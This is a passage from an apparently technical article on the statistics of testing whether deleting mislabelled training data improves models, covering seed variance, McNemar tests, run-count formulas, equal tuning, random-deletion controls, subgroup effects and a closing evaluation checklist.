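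Ajami shows the clearest benefit from cleaning the training data. Its gain of 0.64 points is four times the larger of the two standard deviations between runs. Al-azzawi and colleagues suggest that the type of error matters. About 70% of the lines removed from Muharaf's training set were in the wrong script. Ajami had a larger share of badly cropped or rotated lines, which teach the model false links between shapes and characters.

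The study's significance tests compare cleaning both the training and test sets with cleaning neither, so they do not test the effect of cleaning the training data alone. The study also had no random-deletion control. It did not report the score of the model trained on cleaned data on the original test set, which is the score a team with no clean test set would see.

### Separating a gain from chance

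An accuracy of 90% on 10,000 test examples has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, which measures how much the score would vary across different samples of test examples. If two models are evaluated on separate test sets of this size, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.42 points, so a gain of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance.

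A paired test is more sensitive because it compares the models on the same examples and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. Suppose only the cleaned model is right on 260 examples and only the original model is right on 200. The gain is again 0.6 points, but its standard error is now about √460 / 10,000, or 0.21 points. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.5% of the time if each of the 460 examples were equally likely to favour either model.

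That result applies only to those two trained models. Retraining on the same data with another seed would also change some of the model's predictions. To show that deletion itself helps, an experiment has to repeat the training with different seeds.

For Jordan's CIFAR-10 network, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points between seeds, and the best and worst of the 60,000 runs differed by 1.4 points. Nearly all of this variation came from the limited size of the test set. Jordan estimated that accuracy on unlimited data would have a standard deviation of only 0.03 points. For two-class problems, Jordan also derived a way to predict the variation from one measurement:

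$$\text{standard deviation between seeds} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}}$$

where n is the number of test examples. With 10% error and 10,000 examples, this is 0.22 points. The formula assumes that the networks are well calibrated as a group and that their accuracy on unlimited data barely varies.

Other training runs are less stable. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) found that changing the seed alone could shift results on CIFAR-10 by 0.5 points. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) contrasts Picard's ImageNet figures with certified robustness, which measures how often a proof can guarantee that small changes to an input won't change the prediction. Certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds.

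The scores of fine-tuned language models often vary by several points, according to *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) and Kirouane and Petrocheilos.

| Training | Runs | Standard deviation (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 50 | 0.1 | *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* |
| Small network on CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.15 | Jordan |
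| BERT-base on MRPC (detecting paraphrases) | 1,000 | 0.80 | Jordan |
| BERT-large on MRPC | 1,000 | 2.24 | Jordan |
| Language model on RTE | 5 | about 4.3 | *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* |
| Qwen3-4B on five subjects | 3 | mostly 1–3, up to 6.9 | *ParetoRSI-Gym* |
| Qwen3.6-35B on Greek reasoning | 3 | 4.4 | Kirouane and Petrocheilos |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs that each condition needs:

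$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference. With this many runs, an experiment has a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gain of 0.3 points takes six runs per condition when σ is 0.15. Detecting the 2.2 points in the worked example would take about 84 runs per condition when σ is 4.4.

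Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ. The Greek model scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and the 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two similar scores and one much lower score also suggest that the scores don't follow a bell curve, so an experiment should report every run as well as the average.

Each repetition of the experiment should rerun the detector. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits in two orders that differed only in the positions of two examples. Moving one of these examples later in training greatly reduced its influence score. An experiment that calculates the flags once and then retrains ten times measures how well that one list of flags works, and the list may be unusually good or bad. Using the same seed with and without deletion doesn't solve the problem, because even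 a tiny change to the initial parameters can produce as much variation as a new seed, an earlier finding that Jordan confirmed.

### Tuning each model equally

Deleting data can change which training settings work best. If the number of passes stays the same, a smaller training set means fewer training steps. Cleaner data may also need less regularisation, as George and colleagues found. If the experimenter keeps the old settings, deletion may look worse than it is.

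The model trained on all the data needs the same attention. On handwritten digits with uniform label noise, Toner and Storkey's network reached 34.2% accuracy when it trained for the full schedule and 88.4% when it stopped early, using noisy validation labels. A detector compared only with the first of these models could take credit for 54 points that early stopping provides without deleting anything. (Stopping early didn't always help, and it slightly lowered accuracy in one CIFAR-10 setting.)

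Each condition, including the random-deletion control, should therefore get the same number of tuning attempts. If the cleaned model gets ten attempts and the original gets one, the cleaned model is more likely to end up with a setting that suits it, even if the final test set is not used for tuning.

### Types of error, deletion sizes and subgroups

Injected errors make oracle deletion easy. *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing* (2026) adds errors to maps of buildings in aerial or satellite images. It scores how well a method ranks the damaged maps, and it provides clean test data to evaluate models trained on the maps the method selects. But a detector that finds injected errors may miss natural ones, as self-influence seemed to do on Natural Questions. Datasets with two sets of labels, such as CIFAR-10N, also allow oracle deletion of natural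 errors.

A protocol should also fix a range of deletion sizes in advance, such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the data, and report the result for each alongside the result of deleting the same amount at random. This prevents a method from being judged on a single favourable size. Jiang and colleagues repeated their removal experiments 50 times and plotted accuracy as the deletions accumulated, with a confidence interval around each curve. The main result should still be the one for the deletion size selected on the tuning set, even if another size did better on the test set.

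Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on a small group falls sharply. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the test set. If its accuracy falls by 20 points while accuracy on everything else rises by one point, overall accuracy rises by about 0.6 points. In Al-azzawi and colleagues' study, reviewers found that many of the correct lines the detector flagged contained numbers or special symbols, which were rare in the training data. The reviewers kept these lines, but automatic deletion would have made these characters even rarer.

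Measuring accuracy on small groups requires a large test set. With 200 examples from a group and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2.8 points, so only a large change would be detectable. Reporting results by class helps, but it can hide effects on rare subtypes within a class. Grouping the test examples by how many similar examples are in the original training set would show whether the deletions mainly hurt predictions on unusual cases.

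### A checklist

A claim that a method detects wrong labels needs:

- precision and recall, measured against correct labels that the detector did not use
- results for several numbers of flags, compared with random flagging and with training loss
- natural errors as well as injected ones

A claim of debugging value needs retraining and:

- a test set that guided no choice and whose labels do not share the training set's errors
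- accuracy on the full data, and after random, class-matched and loss-based deletion of the same number of points
- oracle deletion where the correct labels are known, and the same procedure on clean data
- equal tuning for every condition, and enough repetitions of the whole procedure to distinguish the gain from seed variation
- results for several deletion sizes, with error by class and for rare groups
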